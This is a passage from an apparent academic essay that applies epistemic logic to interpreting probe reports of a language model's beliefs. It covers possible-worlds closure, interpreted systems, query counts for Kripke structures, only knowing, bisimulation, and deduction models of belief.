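Table B fails because of closure, which many philosophers regard as the main defect of the possible-worlds account. Robert Stalnaker, who defended that account in the 1980s, accepted closure and tried to explain why it is less damaging than it looks. On his theory, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. The content of a belief state is a division of the possible worlds into those the state leaves open and those it excludes, and sentences are only a way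 of describing that content.

Suppose Zoe hears clucking and excludes every world without a hen in the yard. Every world without an animal in the yard is also a world without a hen there, so she has excluded those too. She does not need to infer "there is an animal" from "there is a hen", because "there is an animal" is a less specific description of the state she is already in. Understood this way, closure does not predict which sentences she would accept if someone read them out to her.

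Seel (1991), in *The Logical Omniscience of Reactive Systems*, makes a related argument about machines. He argues that omniscience looks like a problem when we assume that an agent thinks by manipulating formulas and that its manipulations mirror proofs in the logic. Some reactive systems respond to their surroundings through fast mechanisms that involve no formulas. A logician can still formally describe what such a system knows, although Seel thinks the problem of omniscience then returns in a different form.

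People do learn things by deduction, however. *In Defence of Logical Omniscience*, a master's thesis from the University of Tartu, sets out Stalnaker's two-part explanation. The first part treats the information gained by deduction as information about language. Fermat's last theorem, if true, is true in every possible world, so on Stalnaker's theory anyone who believes anything believes the proposition it expresses. Before they had a proof, mathematicians lacked the information that the sentence stating the theorem expresses a truth. The second part is that a person may have several separate dispositions to act, each with its own content, and deduction integrates them.

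If this is right, a table may fail the test even though the content of the model's state is closed, because the probe has described that content wrongly.

### The defence applied to Table B

On this view, at least one of Table B's verdicts on p, p→q and q is a mistake. Reversing any one of the three would make the table pass, and deciding which one to reverse requires evidence about the probe's errors.

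The diagnosis is plausible in many cases, given how badly some probes handle negated sentences. But a defender of closure could blame the probe for any failing table, so the defence needs evidence from outside the table. Stalnaker's theory suggests looking at what the model does. Suppose a researcher tells the model to start the migration if it is safe. If the model starts it without further checks, that is some evidence that its state excludes the worlds where the migration is unsafe, and that the probe missed this. If the model stops to ask whether the migration is safe, yet relies on the backup in one task and on the conditional in another, the probe's "no" for q looks more accurate.

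Stalnaker's point about language helps little with this second outcome. It suits long theorems, where someone can plausibly fail to see what a sentence means. In Table B, the model also accepts a conditional that contains the sentence q, and it is hard to argue that the model misunderstands "the migration is safe to run" only when the sentence stands alone.

A lack of integration explains the reports better. Suppose the model has two belief states that it has not combined. The first excludes the worlds without a backup but leaves open worlds with a backup and an unsafe migration. The second excludes only the worlds with a backup and an unsafe migration, so it leaves open worlds with no backup and an unsafe migration. Neither state therefore establishes q. Each state is closed under logical consequence, and if we say that the model believes whatever holds throughout at least one of them, we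 get every row of Table B. Table C also becomes possible, with p in one state, ¬p in the other and q in neither. Fagin and colleagues discuss such structures under the name "local reasoning".

Allowing several belief states makes the test much weaker, because an analyst can give each yes formula its own state, containing all the valuations that satisfy it. A table with at least one yes then passes as long as each yes formula is consistent and no single yes formula entails a no formula. Closure holds only for inferences from a single premise, as in the definition of belief⁺ by Fierro and colleagues. An analyst can attribute any failure to combine two premises to another separation between states, so this explanation has little value unless the separation has effects that a researcher can check. For example, the probe's verdict on q might change to yes when a prompt leads the model to use p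 and the conditional in the same task.

The probe may also work well but detect only how the model classifies the sentence in front of it, rather than content. A model could classify q as unsupported and still behave in ways that make sense only if the migration is safe. The probe would then be accurate about the classification but a poor guide to what Stalnaker means by belief.

### Worlds from possible histories

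The worlds in the construction above are only valuations chosen to match a table. Sergot (2008), in *'Interpreted Systems' and Epistemic Logic*, reports a common criticism that such models, when applied to computers, have no clear correspondence to the states a machine can be in. Interpreted systems are one answer, because their worlds come from the situations the machine could be in.

Fagin and colleagues build an interpreted system in stages. Each agent has a local state at each moment, which contains whatever information it has access to. A global state combines all the local states with the state of the environment. A run is one possible history, given as the global state at each successive moment, and a system is a set of runs. The analyst then chooses some atomic sentences and specifies which are true in each global state. With this in place, the definition of knowledge is short:

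An agent knows φ at a moment in a run if and only if φ is true at every moment, in any run, when the agent has the same local state.

In their first example, a sender tries to transmit one bit over a line that can lose messages. The sender repeats the bit until it gets an acknowledgement, and the receiver keeps sending acknowledgements once it has the bit. Before any message arrives, the receiver is in the same local state whether the bit is 0 or 1, so it does not know the bit. After receiving a 1, it is in a state that occurs only in runs where the bit is 1, so it knows the bit is 1. Its state is the same whether or not its acknowledgements get through, so it never knows that the sender has received one.

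Having the same local state is an equivalence relation, so this kind of knowledge obeys S5, including closure. Fagin and colleagues call it external because someone analysing the system ascribes it to the agent, without assuming that the agent computes what it knows or can answer questions about it. The resulting omniscience is so extreme that a program that has just received a very large number knows its prime factors, even if no computer could find them in a reasonable time, because the factors are the same in every run in which it receives that number. A negative probe result is therefore not evidence against knowledge in this sense.

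To apply the definition to a language model, let its local state be its activations just after it reads the line "backup completed" in a log, and let p be the proposition that the database has a usable backup. The model knows p if p is true in every possible history that leads to those activations. Suppose the logging software occasionally prints the line after saving an empty file. Then some of those histories contain no usable backup, and the model does not know p. An analyst who leaves out the histories with faulty logs will conclude that the model knows p, even though nothing inside the model is different.

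Fagin and colleagues acknowledge that the designer or analyst has to choose the runs. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi had already argued in *What Can Machines Know?* (1986) that the properties of machine knowledge depend "crucially, and in subtle ways" on such assumptions. The choice of local state matters too, because an analyst who uses only the activations of one layer, or rounds them off, will treat more histories as indistinguishable and so ascribe less knowledge.

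Under special conditions, the histories and the sentences give the same result. Fagin and colleagues consider a knowledge base, a program that receives facts about an unchanging world and answers queries. They assume that everything it receives is true, that it starts with no information, and that the choice and order of the facts carry no further information. It then knows a non-modal formula ψ exactly when ψ follows from the facts it has received. The proof resembles the one for the existence test. If ψ does not follow, some valuation makes all the facts true and ψ false, and the system contains a run with that valuation in which the knowledge base receives the same facts.

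The match disappears if the order of the facts carries information. Suppose there is a convention that the knowledge base receives p first whenever p is true. If it receives q first, it knows ¬p, because p is false in every run that begins with q. But ¬p does not follow logically from q, so this knowledge can't be recovered from the stored sentences alone. A language model could be in a similar position if its company's logs always mention any failed backup on the first line. It could then infer from a log that opens with something else that the backup had not failed.

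S5 knowledge is always true, but beliefs can be false, so an account of belief needs a different accessibility relation. One option is to count only normal histories as possible, for instance those in which the logging software works. The model then believes p if p is true in every normal history that leads to its present activations, and in an abnormal history the belief may be false. The model is a KD45 agent as long as each of its internal states occurs in at least one normal history. In a state that occurs in no normal history, it has no accessible worlds and so believes everything, which K45 allows.

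Interpreted systems do not specify what a local state contains. De Lima, Lorini and Schwarzentruber (2023), in *Base-based Model Checking for Multi-Agent Only Believing (long version)*, also compute the accessible worlds from the agent's state, but they identify that state with a set of stored sentences. For a language model with no such set, the analyst would have to describe the situations in which people might use the model, the texts it might read in each, and the activations those texts would produce. A table of probe reports does not contain this information, however many sentences the researcher probes.

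## How many reports it takes to determine a Kripke structure

Table A fits more than one Kripke structure, and those structures differ on sentences that nobody probed. The table's only yes is for p (the database has been backed up), so p is true at every accessible world. That leaves four valuations, which differ on q (the migration is safe to run) and r (the restore was tested). As before, q and r are both false at w₁ and both true at w₂. Of q and r, only q is true at w₃ and only r is true at w₄. The table's four noes require q to be true at one accessible world and false at another, and likewise for r. Seven sets of worlds meet these conditions.

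| Accessible worlds | What the agent believes besides p | q↔r |
|---|---|---|
| w₁, w₂ | q and r are both true or both false | believed |
| w₃, w₄ | exactly one of q and r is true | negation believed |
| w₁, w₂, w₃ | if r, then q | neither |
| w₁, w₂, w₄ | if q, then r | neither |
| w₁, w₃, w₄ | q and r are not both true | neither |
| w₂, w₃, w₄ | at least one of q and r is true | neither |
| w₁, w₂, w₃, w₄ | nothing further | neither |

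The differences could affect what the model does. Suppose it learns that someone has tested the restore, so it drops the worlds where r is false. It now believes that the migration is safe if it started with w₁ and w₂, but that it is not safe if it started with w₃ and w₄, even though both starting points give the five answers in Table A.

A yes for q↔r would single out the set containing only w₁ and w₂, but a no would leave the other six sets. In the worst case, the analyst needs four more answers. Suppose the model leaves all four worlds open. To confirm this, the analyst has to exclude the set that lacks only w₁, and only a sentence that is false at w₁ and true at the other three, such as q∨r, can do that. Each of the other worlds needs its own query for the same reason. With the original five, the total is nine answers, one more than an analyst would need by starting again with better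 questions.

### The number of queries for one agent

With n atomic sentences there are 2ⁿ valuations. What a KD45 agent believes about those atoms depends only on which valuations occur among its accessible worlds. Any set of valuations is possible except the empty one, which gives

2^(2ⁿ) − 1

candidates. A sequence of k yes/no answers can come out in at most 2ᵏ ways, so it can distinguish at most 2ᵏ candidates. With 2ⁿ − 1 answers, that is only half of 2^(2ⁿ), which is too few. At least 2ⁿ answers are therefore necessary in the worst case, even if the analyst chooses each query after seeing the previous answers.

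The same number of reports is enough. For each valuation, the analyst asks whether the agent believes the negation of the conjunction that describes it. For w₂, this negation is ¬(p∧q∧r). A yes means that the agent has excluded the valuation, and a no means that the valuation occurs at some accessible world. After 2ⁿ answers, the analyst knows every valuation that occurs at an accessible world.

| Atoms | Queries needed in the worst case | Candidate sets |
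|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 15 |
| 3 | 8 | 255 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | a number with 315,653 digits |

For comparison, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's dataset had about 22,700 statements. That many queries would be enough for fourteen atoms but not fifteen. With fourteen atoms, each query would be the negation of a fourteen-part conjunction, which is harder than anything in that dataset.

An agent with firm opinions takes fewer queries. The analyst can divide the valuations into those where p is true and those where it is false, and ask whether the agent has excluded each half. The analyst then divides any remaining half by q, then by r, and so on. If m valuations occur among the accessible worlds, at most m blocks remain at each stage, and each requires two queries at the next, so the total for n atoms is at most 2mn. For twenty atoms and four valuations, that is 160 queries instead of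 more than a million. But an agent with settled views on ten of the atoms and none on the other ten leaves 1,024 valuations open, and the bound rises to 40,960 because the agent must report separately that it has not excluded each one.

These counts assume that the agent's beliefs are closed and that the probe makes no mistakes. Without closure, the analyst would have to ask about every sentence separately.

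### What a full set of answers leaves open

All 2ⁿ answers together determine which valuations of the atoms on the analyst's list the agent leaves open, but not the Kripke structure itself. An agent with two accessible worlds, w₁ and w₂, believes the same sentences as an agent with a hundred copies of each. The answers also do not show which world is the real one, since a KD45 agent can be mistaken.

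With infinitely many atoms, the reports may not determine even that set. *Multi-Agent Only Knowing* (Halpern and Lakemeyer, 2018) explains that there are then far more sets of worlds than bodies of belief, so different sets can support the same beliefs. For example, removing one valuation from the set of all valuations gives the agent no new beliefs. Any formula mentions only finitely many atoms, so if it is false at the missing valuation, it is also false at another that agrees on those atoms. This cannot happen with finitely many atoms, because a single conjunction can then describe a valuation completely.

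### Only knowing

Few analysts will run a million queries. They can get a unique answer from a short table by assuming that its yes formulas, together with what follows from them, are all that the agent believes. Levesque gave this assumption a precise form, which he called only knowing. Let W be the set of accessible worlds, and let the conceivable worlds be all the valuations. Halpern and Lakemeyer present the two notions that he added to ordinary belief, B:

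- Nα is true if and only if α is true at every conceivable world outside W.
- Oα, "the agent knows only α", means Bα ∧ N¬α.

Bα holds when α is true at every world in W, and N¬α holds when α is false at every world outside W. Oα therefore holds when W consists of exactly the worlds where α is true. Although the name refers to knowledge, Halpern and Lakemeyer use the logic K45 and invite readers to substitute "believe" for "know".

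For Table A, α is p. An agent that believes only p has all four worlds w₁ to w₄ accessible, as in the maximal model described earlier, so it has no belief about q↔r. The four noes follow from the assumption, so they are no longer needed as evidence.

The largest fitting set of worlds is a better choice than the smallest because there may be no single smallest set. If two sets of worlds fit the same table, so does their union, because every yes formula is true throughout both sets and every no formula is still false somewhere. A table with finitely many atoms therefore has exactly one largest fitting set, if it has any. Table A, however, has two fitting sets that cannot lose a world without violating the table, {w₁, w₂} and {w₃, w₄}, and they yield opposite verdicts on q↔r.

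The only-knowing assumption is reasonable when the analyst can read everything the agent has stored. *Multi-Agent Only-Knowing Revisited* (Belle and Lakemeyer, 2010) describes this use, in which the sentences that a knowledge base does not entail are exactly those not believed. A probe does not give the analyst a complete list of what is stored. The table marks an unprobed sentence with a dash, and only knowing changes that dash to a no unless the sentence follows from the yes formulas. A missing report is evidence against a belief only if the belief would probably have produced a report. Nobody probed the model behind Table A for q↔r, so the missing yes is no evidence about whether the model believes it.

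The resulting error is likely to be that beliefs the model holds are left out. Researchers mostly probe simple sentences and rarely conditionals, so the atoms tend to be unrelated in the largest fitting set. A model that has read the company's migration manual may well believe that a migration is safe only if someone has tested the restore. Table A has no row for this, so under only knowing the model counts as not believing it. An analyst can check for this problem by running the probe on a random sample of unprobed sentences, including compound ones. If the probe returns a yes for any sentence that should get a no under the assumption, the assumption is false.

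Any new yes can also overturn earlier conclusions. If the probe later returns a yes for q↔r, all the agent believes is p ∧ (q↔r), and the largest set shrinks from four worlds to two. Levesque designed his logic to capture default reasoning, which works the same way. If all someone knows is that Tweety is a bird and that birds typically fly, they can reasonably conclude that Tweety flies, but further information could make that conclusion unreasonable.

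De Lima, Lorini and Schwarzentruber give an example in which one agent faces the same difficulty in determining another's beliefs. A committee of three votes in secret on three candidates. No member may vote for a co-author, each member has one co-author among the candidates, and everyone knows who was admitted to the interviews. Member 1 knows that member 2 knows the rules and the results, and can therefore work out much of what member 2 believes, including how members 2 and 3 voted and that member 1 voted for one of two candidates. This is all that member 2 believes about the votes, but member 1 does not know that, because member 2 could have learned more. Similarly, a researcher with a short report table can work out some of a model's beliefs but cannot tell whether it has others.

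### Nested belief with one agent

For a single agent with introspection, asking whether the model believes that it believes p, or believes that it has no opinion on q, provides no new information. As Halpern and Lakemeyer note, a K45 agent's beliefs about non-modal formulas, those that do not mention belief, determine all its other beliefs.

This is because the agent has the same accessible worlds at every world it considers possible. If it believes p, then "the agent believes p" is true at all of those worlds, so it believes that too. If it does not believe q, then "the agent does not believe q" is true at all of them, so it believes that as well. Table A therefore implies a yes for both nested sentences, and asking about them does not help to choose among the seven sets.

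### A second agent

Nested reports become informative when they concern someone else. Suppose an engineer at the company is about to start the migration. Whether the model warns her may depend on what it believes she believes about the backup. To keep the numbers small, let p be the only atom.

At depth 1, the analyst asks only what the model believes about p. There are two valuations and therefore three belief states: the model believes p, believes ¬p, or believes neither. Two queries are enough to identify the model's state.

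At depth 2, the analyst also asks what the model believes about the engineer's beliefs about p. A possibility now has two parts, a valuation and a belief state for the engineer. She has the same three options, so there are 2 × 3 = 6 possibilities. The model can leave open any non-empty set of them, which gives 2⁶ − 1 = 63 belief states. Six queries are necessary and sufficient, one for each possibility. One of them is whether the model believes the negation of

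p ∧ ¬(the engineer believes p) ∧ ¬(the engineer believes ¬p),

which describes the case where the backup exists and the engineer has no opinion about it.

At depth 3, the engineer's part of each possibility includes what she believes about the model's beliefs. She then has 63 possible states, so there are 2 × 63 = 126 possibilities.

| Depth | Possibilities, and so queries | Belief states of the model |
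|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2² − 1 = 3 |
| 2 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2⁶ − 1 = 63 |
| 3 | 2 × 63 = 126 | 2¹²⁶ − 1 ≈ 8.5 × 10³⁷ |

Depth 4 would take about 1.7 × 10³⁸ queries. The number of queries also grows quickly with the number of atoms. With three atoms, p, q and r, the engineer has 255 possible states at depth 1, so determining the model's state at depth 2 takes 8 × 255 = 2,040 queries. The truth-probe experiments described earlier give little indication of how a probe would handle a sentence about what an engineer believes.

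Belle and Lakemeyer use this construction to extend only knowing to several agents. A k-structure for one agent is a set of pairs, each consisting of a world and a (k − 1)-structure for the other agent. They allow the set to be empty, as K45 does, whereas the counts above exclude the empty set. An agent who knows only α still considers possible exactly the pairs at which α is true, so an analyst can also apply the only-knowing assumption to nested reports.

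*A model-theoretic analysis of knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, 1991) developed the idea of building belief states level by level, for knowledge that satisfies S5. *Exploiting Belief Bases for Building Rich Epistemic Structures* (Lorini, 2019) adapts this construction to agents without introspection, then replaces it with a more compact one that starts from belief bases. Without introspection, even a single agent's nested reports carry information, because its accessible worlds can vary from world to world. If the agent always has at least one accessible world, the one-atom counts are again 3, 63 and 2¹²⁶ − 1, with the agent's own belief state at each world replacing the engineer's.

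Lorini requires that anything the agent considers possible at one level extend something it considers possible at the level below, and that everything possible at the lower level have at least one such extension. For example, if the model believes p at depth 1, then at depth 2 it can leave open any non-empty set of the three possibilities in which p is true, which gives seven states. Another seven extend the belief in ¬p. If the model leaves both valuations open at depth 1, it must keep at least one possibility for each, which gives 7 × 7 = 49 states. The total is 63.

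### Agreement up to a finite depth

Logicians use the notion of bisimulation to say when two worlds are indistinguishable by any formula. The worlds may belong to the same structure or to different ones. They are bisimilar if someone can pair up worlds, starting with these two, so that:

1. paired worlds have the same valuation;
2. for each agent, every world accessible from one member of a pair is paired with some world accessible from the other member, in both directions.

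Bisimilar worlds satisfy the same formulas, a theorem that *A meta-modal logic for bisimulations* (2025) treats as one of the foundations of modal logic. Formulas therefore can't distinguish one copy of a world from many. For example, a bisimulation can pair a hundred copies of w₁ with a single w₁, so all of them satisfy the same formulas.

A weaker notion is enough for a finite table because its formulas have a maximum depth. The depth of a formula is the largest number of belief operators nested inside one another, so "the model believes p" has depth 1 and "the model believes that the engineer believes p" has depth 2. Two worlds are 0-bisimilar if they have the same valuation. They are (n + 1)-bisimilar if they also satisfy the second condition with accessible worlds that are n-bisimilar.

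Suppose the same facts hold at the real worlds of two structures, and the engineer has the same beliefs there. In both structures, the model believes p. In one, it believes that the engineer believes p, while in the other it believes that she has no opinion on p. The two real worlds are 1-bisimilar, because each accessible world in one structure has a partner with the same valuation in the other. They are not 2-bisimilar, because the partners differ in what the engineer believes. An analyst who never asks about the engineer's beliefs cannot tell the structures apart.

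With finitely many atoms, two worlds are n-bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same formulas of depth at most n. The proof uses a characteristic formula for each world, a single formula of depth n that is true at exactly the worlds n-bisimilar to it. At depth 0, the formula states which atoms are true and which are false. At each further depth, it adds which characteristic formulas of the previous depth hold at some accessible world, and that no others do. *Propositional modal logic with implicit modal quantification* (2018) points out that such a formula stays finite even if a world has infinitely many accessible worlds, because there are only finitely many characteristic formulas at the previous depth. *Inquisitive bisimulation* (2018) proves a similar result for a logic that covers questions as well as statements, and stresses that it depends on having finitely many atoms.

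A finite structure is therefore always enough for a finite table. For each depth, *Locally Finite Knowledge Structures* (2011) describes a finite Kripke structure that represents everything the agents could know down to that depth. Its worlds are the maximal consistent sets of formulas up to that depth.

### Why finite tables do not fix every depth

With more than one agent, a finite table that uses only the individual belief operators never fully determines the structure. If its deepest formula has depth d, a structure that fits the table can always be altered at depth d + 1 without changing any answer. Each of the three states at depth 1 has at least seven extensions at depth 2. At depth 3, each of the model's possibilities includes one of the engineer's states, which itself has at least seven extensions. The model's beliefs can leave open any non-empty set of these, so even a belief state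 with only one possibility has at least 2⁷ − 1 = 127 extensions. The same argument applies at every greater depth.

What agents know must be true, so one might expect knowledge to be easier to determine than belief. Some patterns of nested knowledge are in fact impossible. *"Knowing Whether," "Knowing That," and The Cardinality of State Spaces* (Hart, Heifetz and Samet, 1996) gives an example in which Adam takes a phone call from Godot and leaves a message about it on Eve's answering machine, which she doesn't check. Eve does not know that Adam knows about the call, and Adam does not know that she lacks this knowledge. But Eve could not learn that Adam is unsure about this without also learning that he knows about the call. If he had missed the call, he would have been certain that Eve did not know he had received it, so his uncertainty would tell her that he took it.

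Dependencies of this kind disappear if we ask about "knows whether" instead of "knows that". An agent knows whether X if it knows that X or knows that not-X. Hart and colleagues consider the series "X", "agent 1 knows whether X", "agent 2 knows whether agent 1 knows whether X", and so on, together with the corresponding series that starts with agent 2. They prove that every combination of truth values for these statements is possible.

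Hart and colleagues construct a structure in which each world is a pair of infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, one for each agent. The two sequences share their first digit, which indicates whether X is true. Each later digit in agent 1's sequence indicates whether agent 1 knows the digit one place earlier in agent 2's sequence, and vice versa. Agent 1 cannot distinguish two worlds if its own later digits are the same in both and so are the digits of agent 2's sequence that it knows. Hart and colleagues then show by induction that the digits have their intended meanings. Since the sequences can be chosen freely, two agents and a single fact are enough to produce as many knowledge states as there are real numbers.

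*Bisimulation and Hennessy-Milner Logic for Generalized Synchronization Trees* (2017) states the Hennessy–Milner theorem for systems in which each state has finitely many successors under each label. For Kripke structures, this means that if each world has only finitely many accessible worlds for each agent, two worlds that satisfy all the same formulas are bisimilar. The theorem requires agreement on formulas of every depth, and no report table contains them all.

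Suppose the analyst knows that the structure has at most m worlds. Any two candidates then have at most 2m worlds between them. We can group these worlds by valuation, then split the groups at each further depth according to which groups each agent can access from each world. Every depth that makes a difference adds at least one group, and there are at most 2m groups, so the splitting stops by depth 2m − 1. Worlds that agree to that depth are bisimilar. For structures with up to ten worlds, depth 19 is enough. With finitely many atoms and agents, there are finitely many candidates, so finitely many queries can determine the model's belief state at all depths. But a probe's output doesn't provide the bound m, so the analyst would have to justify it in some other way.

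A richer language, such as one that includes common belief, can also help. A sentence is common belief between the model and the engineer if both believe it, both believe that both believe it, and so on without end. In the one-atom example with KD45 agents, suppose the probe returns a yes for "it is common belief between the model and the engineer that p". Then p is true at every world that any chain of the model's and the engineer's beliefs can reach. All of these worlds are bisimilar, so this one answer determines the model's beliefs at every depth. Belle and Lakemeyer's k-structures cannot represent common knowledge, a limit they accept to keep their account simple. *Mathematical Foundations for Joining Only Knowing and Common Knowledge (Extended Version)* (2023) continues the construction beyond the finite depths to include it. Even with a richer language, finite tables would still fail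 to determine most of Hart and colleagues' knowledge states, because there are only as many finite tables as whole numbers, and there are more states than that.

### Learning a structure from queries

Computer scientists have studied the reverse problem, in which a learner tries to identify an unknown formula by asking whether it is true in various Kripke structures. *Characterising Modal Formulas with Examples* (2023) investigates when finitely many labelled structures single out one formula. *Modal Fragments* (2026) states the general result that an algorithm can identify every formula in a class through such queries if and only if another algorithm can compute, for each formula, a finite set of examples that characterises it. One direction is simple, because when a learner stops with the right answer, the examples it has asked about must already rule out every other formula in the class.

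The same reasoning applies to probes. Since no finite table built from individual belief operators determines a belief state at every depth, no strategy for choosing such queries can do so, even if it adapts to earlier answers. If the depth and the list of atoms are fixed, the characteristic formulas provide a strategy that always determines the belief state to that depth, using the number of queries already calculated.

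*Coalgebra Learning via Duality* (2019) comes closer to recovering a Kripke structure. It generalises a standard method for learning automata, which are machines that move between states as they read symbols, and shows how to learn labelled transition systems. The states and labelled arrows of these systems resemble the worlds and accessibility relations of a Kripke structure. The method uses modal formulas as tests and produces the smallest system that the tests cannot distinguish from the original, with bisimilar states merged.

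In the standard method for learning automata, the learner asks a teacher whether the hidden machine accepts a particular input and whether the learner's proposed machine is correct. If the proposed machine is wrong, the teacher supplies a counterexample. Testing a probe on a particular sentence resembles the first question, but a probe offers no way to ask the second. An analyst who has built a Kripke structure from a report table can only test its predictions on more sentences, and even if those predictions are all correct, the structure may still be wrong at an untested depth or on an untested atom.

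## Deduction models: stored sentences with limited inference

No Kripke structure fits Table B, where p and p→q get a yes but q gets a no. If beliefs are stored sentences, a simple explanation is that the model stores both premises but has not derived q.

*The Syntactic Theory of Belief and Knowledge* (Haas, 1983) proposes that an agent's beliefs are sentences stored in its memory. The idea comes from programming practice, where a programmer makes a program believe that snow is white by adding an expression for it to those that represent the program's beliefs. In one of Haas's examples, a mathematics teacher's students accept the axiom of choice, which entails that every set can be well-ordered. On the possible-worlds account, the students already believe this theorem. Haas says this happens because the account describes beliefs but not the reasoning that creates them, so it cannot distinguish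 easy inferences from ones that take a long time.

### Konolige's model

Konolige (1983), in *A Deductive Model of Belief*, built a logic on this idea, with robots and other agents of limited resources in mind. Each agent has a deduction structure, which consists of a base Δ (a set of stored sentences) and a set R of inference rules. Belief is whatever the rules yield:

Bφ is true if and only if Δ ⊢ᴿ φ,

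where Δ ⊢ᴿ φ means that someone can derive φ from Δ by applying the rules in R any number of times. The rules may be incomplete, so some logical consequences of the base may be out of reach.

The limits on such an agent come from missing rules, not a shortage of time. If R contains modus ponens, the rule that takes φ and φ→ψ to ψ, the agent believes the conclusion of a chain of a thousand conditionals. Konolige suggested capping the number of steps by labelling each sentence with the number of applications of modus ponens that produced it, and blocking the rule above a fixed total. Kaplan and Schubert (2000), in *A computational model of belief*, object that these numbers then become part of what the agent believes, although they describe nothing in the world.

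They also report that Konolige required each rule to have a fixed, finite number of premises and a conclusion that a computer can calculate from them. No rule can have the absence of a belief as a premise. An agent in this model that doesn't believe q therefore cannot infer from this that it lacks the belief, whereas a KD45 agent always does.

### Fitting the three tables

For a fixed set of rules R, some deduction structure fits a report table if and only if R derives none of the "no" formulas from the "yes" formulas. If a structure fits the table, its base yields all the "yes" formulas and therefore everything R derives from them. The agent believes all of these formulas, so none of them can be a "no" formula. Conversely, if R derives none of the "no" formulas, the analyst can use the "yes" formulas themselves as the base.

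This is the test for Kripke structures with derivability in place of entailment. The yes formulas no longer need to be consistent.

The base {p} fits Table A with any sound rules, including a complete set. The base {p, p→q} fits Table B as long as the rules do not lead to q. Removing modus ponens may not be enough, because an agent could still reach q by rewriting p→q as "not p, or q" and then eliminating "not p". Table C requires the base {p, ¬p} and rules that do not lead from a contradiction to q, so the agent must lack at least one step of the earlier derivation through "p or q". An agent that can only join two sentences with "and" or split a conjunction into its parts fits all three tables.

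If the analyst may also choose the rules, the model fits every table, because the base can contain the yes formulas and R can be empty. The model therefore explains Table B trivially, but it makes predictions only once the rules are fixed.

### Stored and derived sentences

A yes does not reveal whether the agent stored a sentence or derived it. These four structures all give the verdicts in Table B:

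| Structure | Base | Rules | p∧(p→q) | p∧p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p, p→q | none | no | no |
| 2 | p∧(p→q) | take conjunctions apart | yes | no |
| 3 | p, p→q | form conjunctions and take them apart | yes | yes |
| 4 | p∧(p→q) | form conjunctions and take them apart | yes | yes |

Two further queries, in the last two columns, separate structures 1 and 2 from each other and from the rest. Structures 3 and 4 can each derive the other's base, so they have exactly the same beliefs and no query separates them. They differ only when the base changes. Suppose the backup turns out to be corrupt and the agent deletes whichever stored sentence gave it p. Structure 3 keeps the conditional, but structure 4 loses both p and the conditional because it stored them as a single sentence.

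Queries are also better at showing that an agent lacks a rule than that it has one. If the agent says yes to a rule's premises but no to its conclusion, it lacks that rule. If it says yes to both, it may have the rule, or it may have stored the conclusion separately. Testing it on new premises whose conclusion it can't have met before gives better evidence that it has the rule.

### Belief as an answer to a query

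Kaplan and Schubert's model leaves out the inference rules and represents only the agent's answers to questions. On their view, an agent believes whatever it can see to be true without conscious effort. Most people would say they have long known that Copenhagen is north of Rome, even if they had never considered it, but that they had to work out whether 97 is prime.

Their belief machine has a set of states, a starting state S₀ and two functions. TELL(S, φ) returns the state that results when a machine in state S receives the sentence φ. ASK(S, φ) always returns yes or no in finite time. An agent in state S believes φ exactly when the answer is yes. The machine may store its information in any form, such as maps or diagrams.

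One of their machines stores a list of clauses, each a set of alternatives. It answers yes to a query if every clause of the query contains all the alternatives of some stored clause. Given p and p→q, it stores the clauses "p" and "¬p or q". The query "q" does not contain all the alternatives of either clause, so the machine answers no, which reproduces Table B. If it receives p and later ¬p, it discards p, so those inputs do not produce Table C.

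Another of their machines gives each atom the value 1 for true, 0 for false or ½ for unknown. Negation subtracts the value from 1, "and" takes the lower of two values, "or" takes the higher, and φ→ψ takes the higher of ψ's value and 1 minus φ's. The machine answers yes only to sentences with the value 1. It can produce Table A if q and r are both ½. It cannot produce Table B, because when p is 1 the conditional has the same value as q, and it cannot produce Table C either. When r is unknown, the machine gives r∨¬r the value ½ and answers no, so Kaplan and Schubert are too generous in calling it a complete propositional reasoner. The earlier suggestion to use a sentence like r∨¬r to tell a missing opinion from a missing concept would therefore fail for agents of this kind.

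### Simulating another agent

The purpose of the theory is to justify a common way of working out what someone else believes. We take some sentences that the other agent believes, suppose them ourselves, and see what else we would then accept. As a rule, if the agent believes φ₁, …, φₙ and

ASK(TELL(S₀, φ₁, …, φₙ), ψ) = yes,

we may conclude that the agent believes ψ. Kaplan and Schubert prove the rule sound for machines that meet three constraints:

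- **Repetition:** telling the machine something it already believes does not change what it believes. (They call this closure, but it differs from closure under logical consequence.)
- **Finite basis:** for any state, some finite sequence of sentences takes the machine from S₀ to a state with the same beliefs, without making it give up a belief along the way.
- **Commutativity:** the order of such a sequence makes no difference.

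The proof uses each constraint once. Finite basis means that some sequence χ₁, …, χₘ gives our machine the agent's beliefs. Repetition means that adding φ₁, …, φₙ afterwards changes nothing, since the agent already believes them. Commutativity lets us put the φs first. ψ is among the machine's beliefs after the φs, and the χs only add to those beliefs, so the agent believes ψ. A fourth constraint, for sentences with quantifiers, governs how the machine treats unfamiliar names.

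The rule assumes that both parties have the same machine. This is only roughly true of people, but an analyst can run an exact copy of a language model. The analyst could put p and p→q in the copy's prompt, get a yes for q, and conclude that the original believes q. That conclusion is safe only if the model satisfies the constraints, and experiments on two-step inference give reason to doubt that language models satisfy the repetition constraint.

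### How the two models compare

Each model covers cases the other does not. A belief machine can reject or revise what it receives, whereas a deduction structure only adds sentences to its base. But a deduction structure with complete rules for first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some", can have a belief set that no program can decide. Kaplan and Schubert do not consider this an advantage, because no such agent could exist.

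In machines that accept every sentence and never retract one, the sentences received serve as Konolige's base. Even so, some of these machines match no finite set of rules. Kaplan and Schubert construct one that, after receiving a sentence corresponding to a computer program, has infinitely many beliefs if the program eventually halts and finitely many if it runs for ever. If a finite set of rules gave the same beliefs, applying them until nothing new appeared would identify every program that never halts, which is known to be impossible.

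An infinite set of rules can describe any machine of this accepting kind that also satisfies repetition and commutativity. The set contains a separate rule for each finite base and each conclusion the machine draws from it. Saying that an agent follows rules is therefore uninformative unless the rules are few and general.

### Algorithmic knowledge

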